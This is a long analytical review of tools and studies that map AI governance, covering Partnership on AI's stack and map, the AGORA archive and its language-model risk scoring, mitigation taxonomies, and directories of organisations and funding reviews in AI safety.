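An inventory lists instruments one by one, but a new law often relies on an older standard or repeats an international definition. Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, published jointly with Microsoft, offers three tools for showing such connections. The tools are still "zero drafts", and the drafters have asked for criticism.

The stack runs from declarations of shared values, through laws, down to detailed industry standards. Tanner and colleagues report that it grew from eight layers in 2020 to 15 in 2025. That probably reflects more kinds of instrument in use, although dividing existing kinds more finely would also add layers. A country could publish more guidelines without adding a layer, because each layer is a kind of instrument.

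A stack ordered by abstraction suits texts better than other policy tools. The Commission's fining power would go in the middle, with legislation, and Singapore's toolkits would go near the bottom. A research grant is much harder to place, because money has no level of abstraction.

The map's rows are layers of the stack, and its columns add a second axis of themes, such as transparency, safety and accountability. The themes come from the OECD's AI principles and a risk management framework by NIST, the American standards agency. A user can see, for example, that a theme has plenty of laws but few technical standards.

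Partnership on AI says that such patterns can show where to work and where to avoid duplication. But the published version can't support strong conclusions about gaps. Its drafters call it "far from exhaustive," and it covers mainly developments since 2023 and leaves out important sector-specific rules.

Instruments on the map can be anchors or hooks. An anchor provides a foundation for other efforts, and a hook builds from an anchor towards another theme or layer. These labels depend on how instruments relate to each other, so one instrument can be both, and different people may choose different anchors.

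The main example is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 to deal with the most advanced AI systems. Under the framework, AI developers voluntarily report on how they manage risks. A standards body writing guidance on how to identify those risks could start from the topics that developers already report on instead of inventing its own. The framework would then be the anchor and the new guidance would be a hook.

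The roles change when someone connects the framework to the EU's AI Act, which has its own transparency obligations. Tanner and colleagues describe the framework as a hook here. A company might be able to reuse parts of its voluntary report when it prepares the documents the Act requires. The tools are supposed to reveal such ways to save work, and this reuse fits the drafters' claim that governance can be coherent without every country adopting the same rules.

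But a line between two instruments doesn't show the legal effect of the connection. Providers of general-purpose models may rely on the EU's own code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the Act, as Schwab and colleagues explain, but only an officially published "harmonised standard" creates a legal presumption that they comply. No such standard yet exists for these models. The code, a future standard and the Hiroshima framework could all appear as hooks attached to the same law, although each would give a company quite different legal protection.

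Cross-references are one way to test which instruments serve as anchors. Of the 101 instruments in the twenty-jurisdiction study, 36 name another instrument in the sample. Eight refer to the EU's AI Act or the law amending it, and five to Britain's Online Safety Act. Only a minority of the references are between tiers, and almost all of those go from a lower tier to a higher one, mostly from guidance, codes or strategies to a statute. These numbers are a minimum, since a text can borrow an idea without naming its source. The study also leaves out non-binding international agreements, so it can't show how many countries build on the OECD's principles or the Hiroshima process.

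### What the first users asked for

The Forum for Cooperation on AI, a dialogue series run by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, discussed the three tools in April 2026. Tanner and colleagues summarise the conversation without naming the speakers. They present the mapping as following from the forum's own 2025 recommendations, so the audience was probably sympathetic. Most of its criticism was about how to improve the tools.

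The most frequent request was to keep the stack and map continuously updated, because the landscape can change within a week. In the twenty-jurisdiction study, for example, researchers stopped adding instruments on 30 July 2026 and expected their findings to be out of date within months. Someone would have to pay for the updates, and the summary doesn't name a funder. Participants raised the idea of aligning the stack with the OECD's existing databases, which would at least avoid starting another collection from scratch.

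Participants also wanted the tools to show sectors, especially heavily regulated ones such as health care and finance. The data from Schwab and colleagues support this request. A quarter of their instruments apply to a single sector, and these contain 97 of the 382 provisions, with financial services the largest group. A map that shows only general AI rules would omit much of what applies to a bank or hospital.

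Another concern was that a layer may work differently in practice from how its designers intended, and that an institution can change roles. The participants gave the example of a safety institute that begins by looking out for future risks and later moves towards enforcement. A map that gave safety institutes a permanent place would not show this change, even though companies would notice it.

They also warned against "anchor inflation". If every declaration and framework counts as foundational, the label no longer helps anyone decide where to start. Participants saw the OECD's AI principles and its definition of AI as among the closest things to a universal anchor. This seems reasonable because other bodies often borrow them, but nobody has set a rule for when an instrument counts as an anchor. Governments and companies also have an interest in nominating their own instruments.

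A more practical suggestion was to publish crosswalks between major frameworks. A crosswalk might match a national framework to NIST's, the G7's code of conduct and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, so that a small company could see which requirements it had already met. One participant cautioned that although technical systems can be interoperable, meaning that they exchange and use each other's information, the better aim for laws is compatibility, which lets different policy choices coexist. Confusing these aims can make a political disagreement look like a technical problem.

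### Form and force

The twenty-jurisdiction study lists no hard law for Japan, only five instruments of soft law or strategy. Yet Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to go through check sheets and tests, and a company that refuses can lose the sale. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that people who receive ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey".

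They found similar cases elsewhere. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance on AI that is formally soft law, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended transparency about AI. Industry resisted at first, according to another expert, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. Both recommendations are only sermons in Vedung's terms, but they had more force because of who issued them and what else those bodies could do.

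Financial regulation shows the same pattern on a larger scale. All five financial instruments in the study are soft law, but 15 of their 21 provisions come from bodies with enforcement powers and count as enforceable. A supervisor has an ongoing relationship with the firms it writes to, but its guidance puts little pressure on a developer with no financial licence.

Hard law can be weaker than it looks. None of Britain's twelve binding provisions in the study imposes a duty on providers of general-purpose models. Strictly worded rules can be weak too. Of the 39 absolute bans in the sample, 27 name no way of detecting a breach, a higher share than among conditional bans. Many of the absolute bans are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints, ordinary policing or threats to reputation, while the conditional bans mostly belong to regulatory systems that already have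 supervisors.

The Commission's power to fine is coercive in any classification, but its effect on developers depends on whether they expect the Commission to use it. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers enforcement against the leading AI companies politically fragile. If he is right, companies could learn to ignore the power even though its classification would stay the same.

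The evidence for the gap between an instrument's form and its force is fairly thin. The researchers interviewed experts in only three countries, and the Emirati case came from an expert's written review. They acknowledge that their method alone would have missed the Japanese case, because they code what instruments require and do not observe what people do. There may be many more such cases, or these may be unusual.

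People can obey a rule that does no good, so compliance doesn't show that an instrument works. Chilean customers may now know that they are talking to a chatbot, but they don't necessarily make better decisions as a result. Strong demand for Singapore's sandbox shows that companies wanted help with testing. Finding out whether the sandbox made their systems safer would require comparing them with systems that never went through it.

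## Measuring what AI laws and policies cover

Schwab and colleagues coded individual provisions in 101 instruments. US federal bodies alone have proposed or adopted several times that many documents on AI since 2020, and few research teams could code them all in the same detail. A group at MIT has therefore used a language model to classify them. The results resemble what funders and lawmakers often ask for, a measured list of gaps in AI governance, but the list's reliability depends on which documents the group included and how accurately the model classified them.

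### The AGORA archive

The documents come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive. The Emerging Technology Observatory, part of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), runs it with researchers at Purdue University. AGORA holds laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that "directly and substantively" address AI. According to the Observatory's *Documentation*, AGORA is meant to include every federal law and regulation on AI proposed or enacted since 2020, as well as all executive orders. Staff collect state and foreign documents less systematically.

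One person reads each document and chooses its tags from a list of 77, which covers risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives to comply, and areas of use such as health care. A second person reviews the tags, and the two settle any disagreements.

Arnold, Schiff and colleagues tested this process in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* by giving the same 21 documents to two separate pairs of trained annotators with a detailed codebook. Overall agreement was 0.83 on a measure that allows for chance and on which 1 is perfect. The annotators disagreed a good deal about some tags, however, with scores for individual tags ranging from 0.43 to 1.

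AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that affect AI without mentioning it. For example, it excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include guidance on how that Act applies to discriminatory AI. Arnold and colleagues explain that there could be no limit to the number of older laws relevant to AI, and that people could argue over whether any one of them applies.

The archive also splits up very large laws. Most of the annual US defence authorisation act has nothing to do with AI, and AGORA turns each relevant section into its own document. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* counts 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, all but 36 of them from defence authorisation acts. A single act can therefore count as twenty or more documents, while a short law devoted to AI counts as one.

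### Can a language model do the sorting?

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025) announced a pilot project to sort AGORA's documents into a different set of categories. The most important come from MIT's taxonomy of AI risks, which has 24 kinds of risk in seven domains, from discrimination and toxic content to failures of AI systems themselves. The project also records which of 14 economic sectors a document mentions and which actors it affects, such as developers or organisations that deploy AI.

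The team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. CSET, whose staff took part, reports that the team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to sort over 950 documents. By April 2026 the total had passed 1,000. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) lists further categories, including the stage of an AI system's life and whether a text has become law.

For each risk and sector, the model gives a document a score from 1 to 3.

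| Score | Risk | Sector |
|---|---|---|
| 1, none | The document does not mention the risk | The document does not mention the sector |
| 2, minimal | A brief mention, with no specific measures | A mention, with little about how to govern AI in the sector |
| 3, good | Thorough measures with clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph | A clear account of measures, controls or duties, typically several sentences |

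A high score means that a document goes into detail. It doesn't mean that the measures are sensible or that anyone follows them.

CSET's summary of the pilot names the winning model but doesn't report how often it agreed with the reviewers, and refers readers to MIT's post for the method. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which uses the model's scores for 684 US federal documents, doesn't report the agreement rate either. A simple percentage would not be very informative. By the paper's counts, about 84% of the model's risk scores for those documents were "none", so a reviewer who wrote "none" every time would have agreed with the model that often.

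Six documents may be enough to reject a clearly bad model, but they are too few to show how accurate the best one is on each kind of risk. A model that misjudges a document's coverage of environmental harm one time in three would still get all six right about once in eleven attempts. Rare topics are even harder to test. The model found environmental harm in only 38 of the 684 federal documents, so six documents drawn at random would have about a 70% chance of including none that mention it. For risks from interactions between AI agents, the chance would be over 90%.

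A better test would deliberately include every category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small, similar study of a related tool, using ten AI incident reports that together covered all seven risk domains. For governance documents, the initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* reports that a systematic validation study is still under way, with spot-checks in the meantime.

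The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to overstate coverage when a text contains language about governance. This probably inflates the count for "governance failure", the risk that rules and oversight will not keep pace with AI. Under the scoring instructions, a document shouldn't count just because it describes governance structures, but the model is especially likely to make that mistake. Governance failure is the second most mentioned of the 24 risks in the federal documents, but it might rank lower if people checked every score.

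### What federal documents mention

Hung and colleagues selected federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They measured breadth, the share of the 684 documents that mention a risk or sector, and depth, the share of those mentions that scored 3. The table shows some of their results, with breadth calculated from their counts.

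| Risk or sector | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | | | |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems, and attacks on them | 332 | 49% | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 16% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 39% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 6% | 45% |
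| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 5% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | None to measure |
| **Sectors** | | | |
| National security | 415 | 61% | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 69% |
| Scientific services | 392 | 57% | 41% |
| Information | 310 | 45% | 45% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 39% |
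| Management, administrative and support services | 36 | 5% | 0% |

No risk reaches a depth of 50%, so most documents that mention a risk give it only a few sentences. Among sectors, only national security and public administration exceed 50%. National security might rank lower if AGORA counted each defence act once, although some national security documents may be secret and so missing from the archive.

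Depth is easy to misread without the document counts. Toxic content has the greatest depth of any risk, but only 17 documents treat it in detail, compared with 73 for attacks on AI systems. Finance has about the same depth as health care and only a little less than information, but it has less breadth because few of the documents mention it.

Most economic and social risks get little attention. Only 21 documents mention the concentration of power and benefits in a few hands, one of them in detail. Sixteen mention the devaluation of human work and creativity, none in detail. Hung and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to agree on such questions, which affect many groups and depend on values. Privacy and security, by contrast, fit categories that regulators already use.

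### Comparing coverage with vulnerability

Calling a thinly covered category a gap requires a standard for how much coverage it should have. Hung and colleagues took theirs from a separate MIT study, a three-round Delphi study run in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that the experts came from 37 countries. The standard is better than most because it came from a different exercise than the document count, which made it harder for anyone to choose a standard that would produce the gap they wanted to find.

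Finance received a median vulnerability rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, yet in each of the seven risk domains, fewer than 30% of the documents that mention the domain also mention finance. By contrast, more than half the documents in every domain mention public administration, but its median vulnerability rating is above 4 for only three risks.

To rank the mismatches, Hung and colleagues first put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. They then calculated two scores for each pair of a risk and a sector:

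- Normalised vulnerability = (rating − 1) ÷ 4
- Sector share = documents that mention both the risk and the sector ÷ documents that mention the risk
- **Attention divergence = normalised vulnerability − sector share**
- Adjusted depth = 0.1 + 0.9 × depth
- **Integrated governance divergence = normalised vulnerability − √(sector share × adjusted depth)**

The 0.1 in the adjusted depth stops the coverage value from falling to zero when documents mention a pair only briefly. The square root gives the geometric mean of share and depth, which is lower than their ordinary average when one is high and the other low. Appearing in many documents therefore doesn't fully offset a sector's shallow coverage.

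For example, experts rated the finance sector's vulnerability to fraud at 5, so its normalised vulnerability is (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1.0. Of the documents that mention fraud, 20% also mention finance, so the attention divergence is 1.0 − 0.20 = 0.80.

Calculating the integrated score requires a depth for this particular pair, and the sector's overall depth, 36 ÷ 93 or about 0.39, can substitute for it. The adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.39, or about 0.45. The coverage value is √(0.20 × 0.45), or 0.30, and the integrated score is about 0.70.

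Adding depth makes finance look better covered because its depth is higher than its share. The stand-in for depth may be too high, though, because the definition of depth for a pair doesn't make clear whether a document has to treat the risk, the sector or both in detail. Requiring both would lower the figure. With a share of 0.20, the integrated score is between 0.55 and 0.86 whatever the true depth is, so the mismatch remains large.

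An appendix to the study seems to have swapped the definition of fraud with that of cyberattacks and weapons. If the error is only in the appendix, the counts are unaffected, but someone should check whether the model received the same text.

To calculate a sector's overall score, Hung and colleagues square its 24 divergences, average them and take the square root. Finance has the largest mismatch by attention alone. With depth included, finance and health care have the two largest, and the mismatches for information and national security also look wider than on breadth alone. When Hung and colleagues used 0.05 instead of 0.1, health care and national security changed places, but finance stayed at the top and the broad pattern was the same.

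### Weak points in the formulas

Squaring removes the minus sign, so too much coverage affects the overall score in the same way as too little. Suppose experts rate a sector 3 for some risk, which makes its vulnerability 0.5, and every document on the risk mentions the sector. The divergence is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. A sector with a vulnerability of 1.0 that appears in half the documents has a divergence of +0.5. Both become 0.25 when squared, although only the second sector looks neglected.

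Most divergences in the study are positive, so this probably doesn't affect finance. It matters more for sectors such as public administration, which appear often and have lower ratings. The simplest fix would be to report positive and negative divergences separately.

AI welfare causes a different problem because no federal document mentions it, so the formula for sector share divides zero by zero. Hung and colleagues treat coverage as zero, which adds each sector's full vulnerability to its score. The amount added therefore depends only on experts' judgments of the risk.

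With 24 risks, AI welfare distorts the overall scores only slightly. Suppose a sector's divergence is 0.30 for each of the other 23 risks. Adding AI welfare would raise its overall score to 0.31 if experts had rated it 3, and lower it to 0.29 if they had rated it 1. That could reverse the order of two sectors with nearly equal scores. When Hung and colleagues left AI welfare out, the information sector swapped places with the trade, transportation and utilities sector in the attention ranking, and finance stayed at the top. The problem would be more serious in a map with many empty rows.

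Sector share also does not show how little attention some risks receive. About 32 documents mention finance and fraud together, while only nine mention multi-agent risks at all. If five of those nine also mentioned finance, finance's share would be 0.56, and it would look much better protected against multi-agent risks than against fraud. The scores only compare sectors within a risk, so readers need the breadth table alongside them.

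Hung and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability ratings and shares of documents measure different things. They say the scores give a relative ranking, not the size of any gap, and that a share of 1.0 isn't the target. A divergence of 0.80 for finance therefore doesn't mean that it lacks 80% of the rules it needs.

### Is finance really neglected?

Finance is among the most heavily regulated parts of the economy, but much of that regulation doesn't mention AI. A rule against defrauding customers, for example, applies whether or not the fraud involves AI. AGORA leaves out general rules like this, so the study can find little AI-specific coverage in a sector where regulators already have plenty of power.

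The archive may also miss some AI-specific material. Besides laws, regulations and executive orders, it aims to include only agency documents that attract major popular or scholarly interest, so a routine letter from a supervisor to banks might not qualify. The twenty-jurisdiction study did include such guidance, and finance was its largest sector. That study covers other countries, but the contrast shows how much the choice of documents can affect the result.

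Excluding general laws makes a sector look less protected than it is, but counting bills along with laws makes it look more protected. A bill on AI in banking adds to the coverage of finance even if Congress never votes on it. Several of the texts that did become law took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days. Nobody has measured how far the two errors cancel out, and the result may differ between finance and health care.

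The vulnerability ratings are ambiguous too. If the experts took existing banking law into account and still rated finance extremely vulnerable, their ratings are a good reason to worry. If they considered only how much damage AI could do in a sector that handles money, existing law might already deal with much of that damage.

Hung and colleagues write that their findings "do not necessarily indicate that the identified sectors or risks are inadequately governed", and present the comparison as a guide to where to investigate. They still think finance and health care deserve attention, because AI may cause problems there that general rules don't fully address, such as decisions that nobody can explain. This is reasonable, but the argument comes from other research on those sectors, and the document counts add little support for it.

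AGORA labels documents as proposed, enacted or defunct, so a researcher could easily repeat the analysis using only enacted texts. For finance and fraud, a specialist could then list the general laws that apply and look for AI-assisted scams that those laws don't cover. Finding any would show a regulatory gap, which a low share of documents covering the sector does not show on its own.

### A smaller study of 21 instruments

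*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores 21 prominent instruments from around the world against 29 kinds of risk in eight categories. The instruments include the EU's AI Act, international declarations and AI companies' own safety frameworks. A score of 0 means that an instrument doesn't address a risk, 1 that it mentions it, 2 that it includes some measures, and 3 that it adds enforcement. The author published the scores with excerpts and reasoning, so readers can challenge them individually.

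The average score was 0.64. Only 2% of cells scored 3, nearly all of them for the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. Category averages ranged from 1.04 for alignment and control (whether AI systems do what people want) to 0.30 for economic and systemic risks.

Both studies find that economic and social risks receive little attention. Their agreement is some evidence for the finding, because in one study a person read a few documents from several places, while in the other a model read hundreds from one country. But both looked mainly at texts written about AI. They largely left out employment, competition and environmental law, which are the laws most likely to deal with lost jobs, concentrated markets and power stations. The agreement could partly reflect this omission.

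The two analyses appear to disagree on alignment. It's the best-covered category in the 21 instruments, but only 38 of the 684 federal documents mention the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. Company frameworks explain much of the difference. Anthropic's averages 2.3 on alignment and control, against 1.3 for the AI Act. Anthropic's framework averages only 0.3 on economic and systemic risks, and Google DeepMind's averages 0. According to the post, companies cover the risks they must manage to keep deploying their products and neglect risks they help cause, such as market concentration. Federal agencies have less reason to write about how individual models are trained, so a map of their documents can show a gap that company documents fill, at least on paper.

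The average of 0.64 makes coverage look worse than it is, because instruments score lower for each risk they leave out, and many good laws have a narrow purpose. A law that fully enforces protection against one of the 29 risks and ignores the rest would average about 0.10. Twenty-nine such laws, one for each risk, would together cover every risk, but their average would still be about 0.10. The highest score among binding instruments for each risk would be a better measure of coverage.

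The enforcement finding also depends on the sample. The top score of 3 requires enforcement, so voluntary frameworks and declarations can hardly earn it, and the author chose to include many of them. The 2% figure fairly describes these 21 documents but isn't evidence about AI governance as a whole.

The post lists eleven kinds of risk that get almost no coverage in any of the 21 instruments. The missing measures include ways to monitor AI systems for hidden goals, plans for international coordination in an AI crisis, and regulation aimed at the stability of the whole financial system. A funder could use this as a list of topics to check. For financial regulation, central banks and financial stability bodies would be a sensible place to start, since an instrument can be important to bankers without being prominent in AI governance.

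### Sorting the remedies

A regulator can learn from a map of risks that few documents mention fraud and finance together, but still has to work out what to do about it. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible remedies. It defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, and collects 831 of them from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including the draft EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, a failed California bill, and guidance from the British and American governments.

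They considered several ways to organise the list, including by the risk that a measure addresses and by the actor who carries it out. The scheme that fitted the most items combined the stages of an AI system's life with the distinction between technical measures and measures aimed at people. They revised the categories three times, testing them on a new document each time, and ended with four categories and 23 subcategories.

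| Category | Mitigations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk committees, protection for whistleblowers |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Protecting a model from theft, watermarking |
| Operational process | 295 (36%) | Testing, staged release, plans for incidents |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Publishing risk assessments, access for outside researchers |
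| Fitted no category | 16 (2%) | Avoiding hype, safety culture |

Testing and auditing is the largest subcategory, with 127 mitigations, followed by risk management with 125. Only eight mitigations, from three documents, protect decisions from conflicts of interest. Saeri and colleagues caution that such counts don't show how important a measure is or how many companies use it. The counts also depend heavily on how finely the original documents divide their advice. Two of the 13 documents, from NIST and the British government, supply 373 of the 831 mitigations, or about 45%.

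Documents can also use the same label for different practices. All 13 documents recommend risk management, but they differ on what it includes. Some extend it to monitoring a system after release, while others emphasise a company's rules and culture. "Red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave, covers many methods, and there is little agreement on who should do the testing. Sorting such items into one subcategory makes them easier to find, but two companies that both claim to do red teaming may be doing quite different things.

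The team also tried using language models for this project, but the models sometimes invented, merged or missed mitigations, so people did the extraction. The models were more useful for suggesting categories, and a person reviewed every suggestion. The governance map's team, by contrast, only spot-checks the model's scores. This experience is a reason to want the larger validation study before relying on any single cell, although newer models may make fewer errors and scoring a document is a different task from extracting a list.

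Only seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their mitigations to particular risks, so a regulator worried about fraud in banking would have to work out most of these links alone. Saeri and colleagues call a full mapping between risks and mitigations a critical next step. It would let the regulator look up the relevant mitigations and then check which of them existing rules already require.

Some of the 16 leftovers are broad conditions, such as a "safety-first culture", which an organisation can't put in place in a single step. Others are ordinary quality management, such as building infrastructure that can grow. The rest include national institutes to research and evaluate AI, support for outside safety researchers, and testimony to policymakers. On the activity maps from 2022, testimony would count as advocacy, and support for outside researchers might count as field-building.

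These items were hard to place because most of the taxonomy describes what an organisation should do with its own AI systems. It is therefore a reasonable checklist for a developer or an auditor, but a government using it to plan its own work would find no category for setting up a safety institute.

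## Directories of organisations and maps of funding

Someone looking for a job, a grant or an ally in AI governance mostly needs to know who is working on what. Directories of organisations are meant to provide this information, which lists of laws or mitigations don't include. Funding reviews cover the related question of who pays for the work.

### Three directories

The map at AISafety.com shows organisations, programmes and projects in AI safety, with a searchable list underneath. The first version appeared in 2023, and *Map of AI Safety v2* (2025) announced its replacement. The new map has 16 categories, including governance, advocacy, strategy, forecasting, funding and "capabilities research" (work that makes AI more powerful). An entry can belong to several categories. The Future of Life Institute is in three because it campaigns, works on policy and makes grants. Discontinued projects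 go into a "graveyard", where readers can check whether somebody has already tried an idea.

In March 2026 the map placed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under capabilities research and empirical research, but not governance. A reader who looked only at the governance category would therefore miss three companies that have policy staff and whose leaders signed some of the main governance documents of 2026.

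The site began as a volunteer project that *AISafety.com Resources for AI Safety* describes as a "list-of-lists". Its owner, Søren Elverlin, paid some of the costs himself. According to a draft of the site's *About us* page, it now runs on about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term survival. The money pays one full-time and one part-time salary, and more than 30 volunteers also contribute.

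Anyone can suggest an entry or a correction. Bryce Robertson, the project manager, has published a maintenance schedule because lists like these usually go out of date. Robertson plans to review most of the site's lists every three months and check for new events twice a week. Few directories in this field have a published schedule, and even fewer have paid staff to keep to one.

The web traffic company Similarweb estimated that AISafety.com had 38,800 visits in October 2025. The figure covers the whole site, which also lists courses, events and jobs, so it doesn't show how many people opened the map. *New homepage for AI safety resources* reports that, in the site's user research, many regular visitors knew about only one or two of its ten resource pages. A commenter there from AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group that advises newcomers, wrote that its advisers shared the site more than any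 other resource. This is decent evidence that the site helps people find their way around, but it doesn't show that the map does.

The interactive map at aigov.world covers only AI governance. It appears to date from March 2024, based on the links under *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, which announced an earlier map of AI safety. The organisation Nonlinear funded the governance map, which started from research by Damin Curtis. Users suggest changes through a spreadsheet. One early commenter thought the map would soon need a section for grassroots campaigners such as PauseAI, which wants governments to pause AI development. The map's announcement gave no schedule for updates, and there seem to be no public usage figures.

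A third project, Mapping AI's *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, tries to record what American actors want as well as who they are. It sorts them into twelve groups, from AI companies and chip suppliers to unions, journalists and foundations. According to the project, no other public resource shows where all these actors stand on the main questions. It was still a test version in April 2026. Within weeks, Bloomberg Government's *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026) introduced an interactive map of the companies, lobbyists and money involved in the fight over AI rules in Washington.

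Anyone can submit an entry to Mapping AI. The team reviews each one by hand and uses AI tools to verify it and add details. Mapping AI scores actors on their stance on regulation, when they expect artificial general intelligence, and how dangerous they think AI is. Each score is a weighted average of submissions, with actors' submissions about themselves counting for more than those from outsiders.

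Averages can hide disagreement. If five outsiders judge from executives' speeches that a company wants strict regulation, and five judge from its lobbying that it opposes regulation, the average would be "moderate", which none of them believes. Publishing the range of answers would show the disagreement. The extra weight given to self-descriptions makes sense for when someone expects AGI, since outsiders can only guess, but less sense for a company's stance on regulation, because a company may want to sound more supportive than it is.

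Positions also change faster than names and addresses. The site's sample entry for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists him as preferring "responsible scaling" to pausing. By September 2026 he was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. The two views are compatible, but anyone building a coalition would want to know about the later one.

Mapping AI's *About this project* is open about the politics of the five-person working group behind the map. The group, which includes a political strategist and an economist, wants the map to support a coordinated policy agenda before 2028. Its organising principle is "distribution", or who gets the benefits of AI. This matters to organisations deciding whether to submit information, because the map could help a coalition they don't want to join. The project has had some publicity, such as a listing in May by Digital Humanities Now's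 *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* (2026), but its main pages give no usage figures.

### A map for a different set of funders

Porway's taxonomy for data.org was also meant to help funders, but mostly ones outside the AI safety community. *A Taxonomy for AI / Data for Good* has six main branches:

- regulators and standard-setters
- technical researchers who expand what AI can do
- "solution creators", who help charities and public bodies use data and AI
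- "safeguards", who try to prevent harm
- community builders, who support people in the profession
- journalists, who inform the public

Funders appear separately for convenience, although each of their initiatives would fit the branch it pays for.

OpenAI and DeepMind appear on both Porway's map and the AISafety.com map. Porway gives them as examples of researchers who hope to make AI safe by changing the technology, a branch whose idea of "good" he describes as mainly fairness and equity. The AISafety.com map puts them under capabilities research, which many people in AI safety regard as a source of danger. A foundation would get a rather different idea of what it means to support AI research from one map than from the other.

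The safety map has no category for helping a health charity use its data, or for groups like Black in AI that try to widen access to the profession. It also has no separate category for governments, which Porway puts first. But Porway found only one useful way to divide his regulatory branch, by whether the rules cover what goes into an AI system, what comes out, or how people use it. This would give little help to a funder choosing between drafting bills and advising a regulator, and Porway recommends a more detailed taxonomy of laws and policies.

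His safeguards branch is better developed. It separates groups that try to change companies from groups that try to change nonprofits, and groups working inside an organisation from those working outside. The harms he has in mind are usually human rights violations or environmental damage. Groups worried about human extinction could fit in this branch, but it has no label that readers could use to find them.

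Neither map records budgets. A large company and a one-person project each count as one entry, so a funder can't tell from the entries whether a crowded category is well funded or made up of a dozen groups that are short of money.

Porway's clearest recommendation to the field is a directory of companies that offer nonprofits short-term help with data, with advice on how to use their services. Many companies offer this help, but at different stages of a project, so a charity has to piece the services together. This recommendation is more persuasive than a claim based on an empty category, because Porway starts with a problem that users have and explains why a map would help.

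### From 77 organisations to four projects

Rethink Priorities, which ran the survey of 53 intermediate goals, also commissioned a review of neglected work in AI safety. Michael Dickens wrote it over three months. Rethink Priorities' summary of the review mentions 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations, and identifies three gaps: turning policy ideas into laws and getting governments to adopt them, non-technical work that would be useful if transformative AI arrived soon, and work on what AI will mean for animals.

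Dickens was asked to look at AI safety and governance broadly, but narrowed the review to two fields, advocacy about extreme risks and the welfare of animals after transformative AI, partly to save time and partly because he thought he had the best chance of finding something there. His list covers organisations that work on AI policy and advocacy or on AI for animals. It leaves out organisations that do only technical research, so it can't by itself show that either field is neglected compared with technical research.

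As evidence of neglect, Dickens writes that technical safety research gets much more money than policy work, though he says he made no serious attempt to estimate the amounts. He also cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate. The summary gives "quick estimates" that putting safety ideas into practice gets less than 10% of the funding for all research.

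These figures suggest an imbalance but don't show what the right balance would be. Three researchers per advocate might be too few if one person who drafts bills can use the work of ten researchers, or far too many if persuading a legislature takes years of meetings.

Having chosen the two fields, Dickens collected ideas for projects in them. For most ideas he wrote down a theory of change, the organisations already doing the work, and some arguments for and against. He then picked four:

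1. talking to policymakers about the risk that AI causes human extinction
2. writing legislation to reduce that risk
3. persuading AI companies to train models that give weight to animal welfare
4. finding or testing plans that would improve animals' lives after transformative AI

The list is most useful in supporting the second project. Dickens found only three organisations that wrote such legislation, one of which had mostly shut down. He knew the count might be too low, since authors often don't publish their drafts, so he asked someone who had done this kind of work. That person said few people were doing it and wished there were more. For the first project he named seven organisations, but warned that some had at most one full-time person talking to policymakers.

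The ranking also depended on what Dickens thought was feasible. He considered the welfare of AI systems, the risk of extreme suffering and the gradual loss of human power even more neglected than misaligned AI, but he left them out because he saw almost no chance of solving them before transformative AI arrived. He knew of only one organisation pushing directly for an international treaty, yet the idea didn't make his top four because he didn't know how to carry it out. Leaving out some of the emptiest categories is reasonable, but it means that his views on feasibility mattered more than the count.

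His conclusions also depended on his views on timing. He gave a 25–75% chance of transformative AI within five years, although the summary gives the same range for five to ten years. Someone who thought thirty years more likely could accept every entry on his list and still choose policy research over advocacy, because research would have time to produce a consensus.

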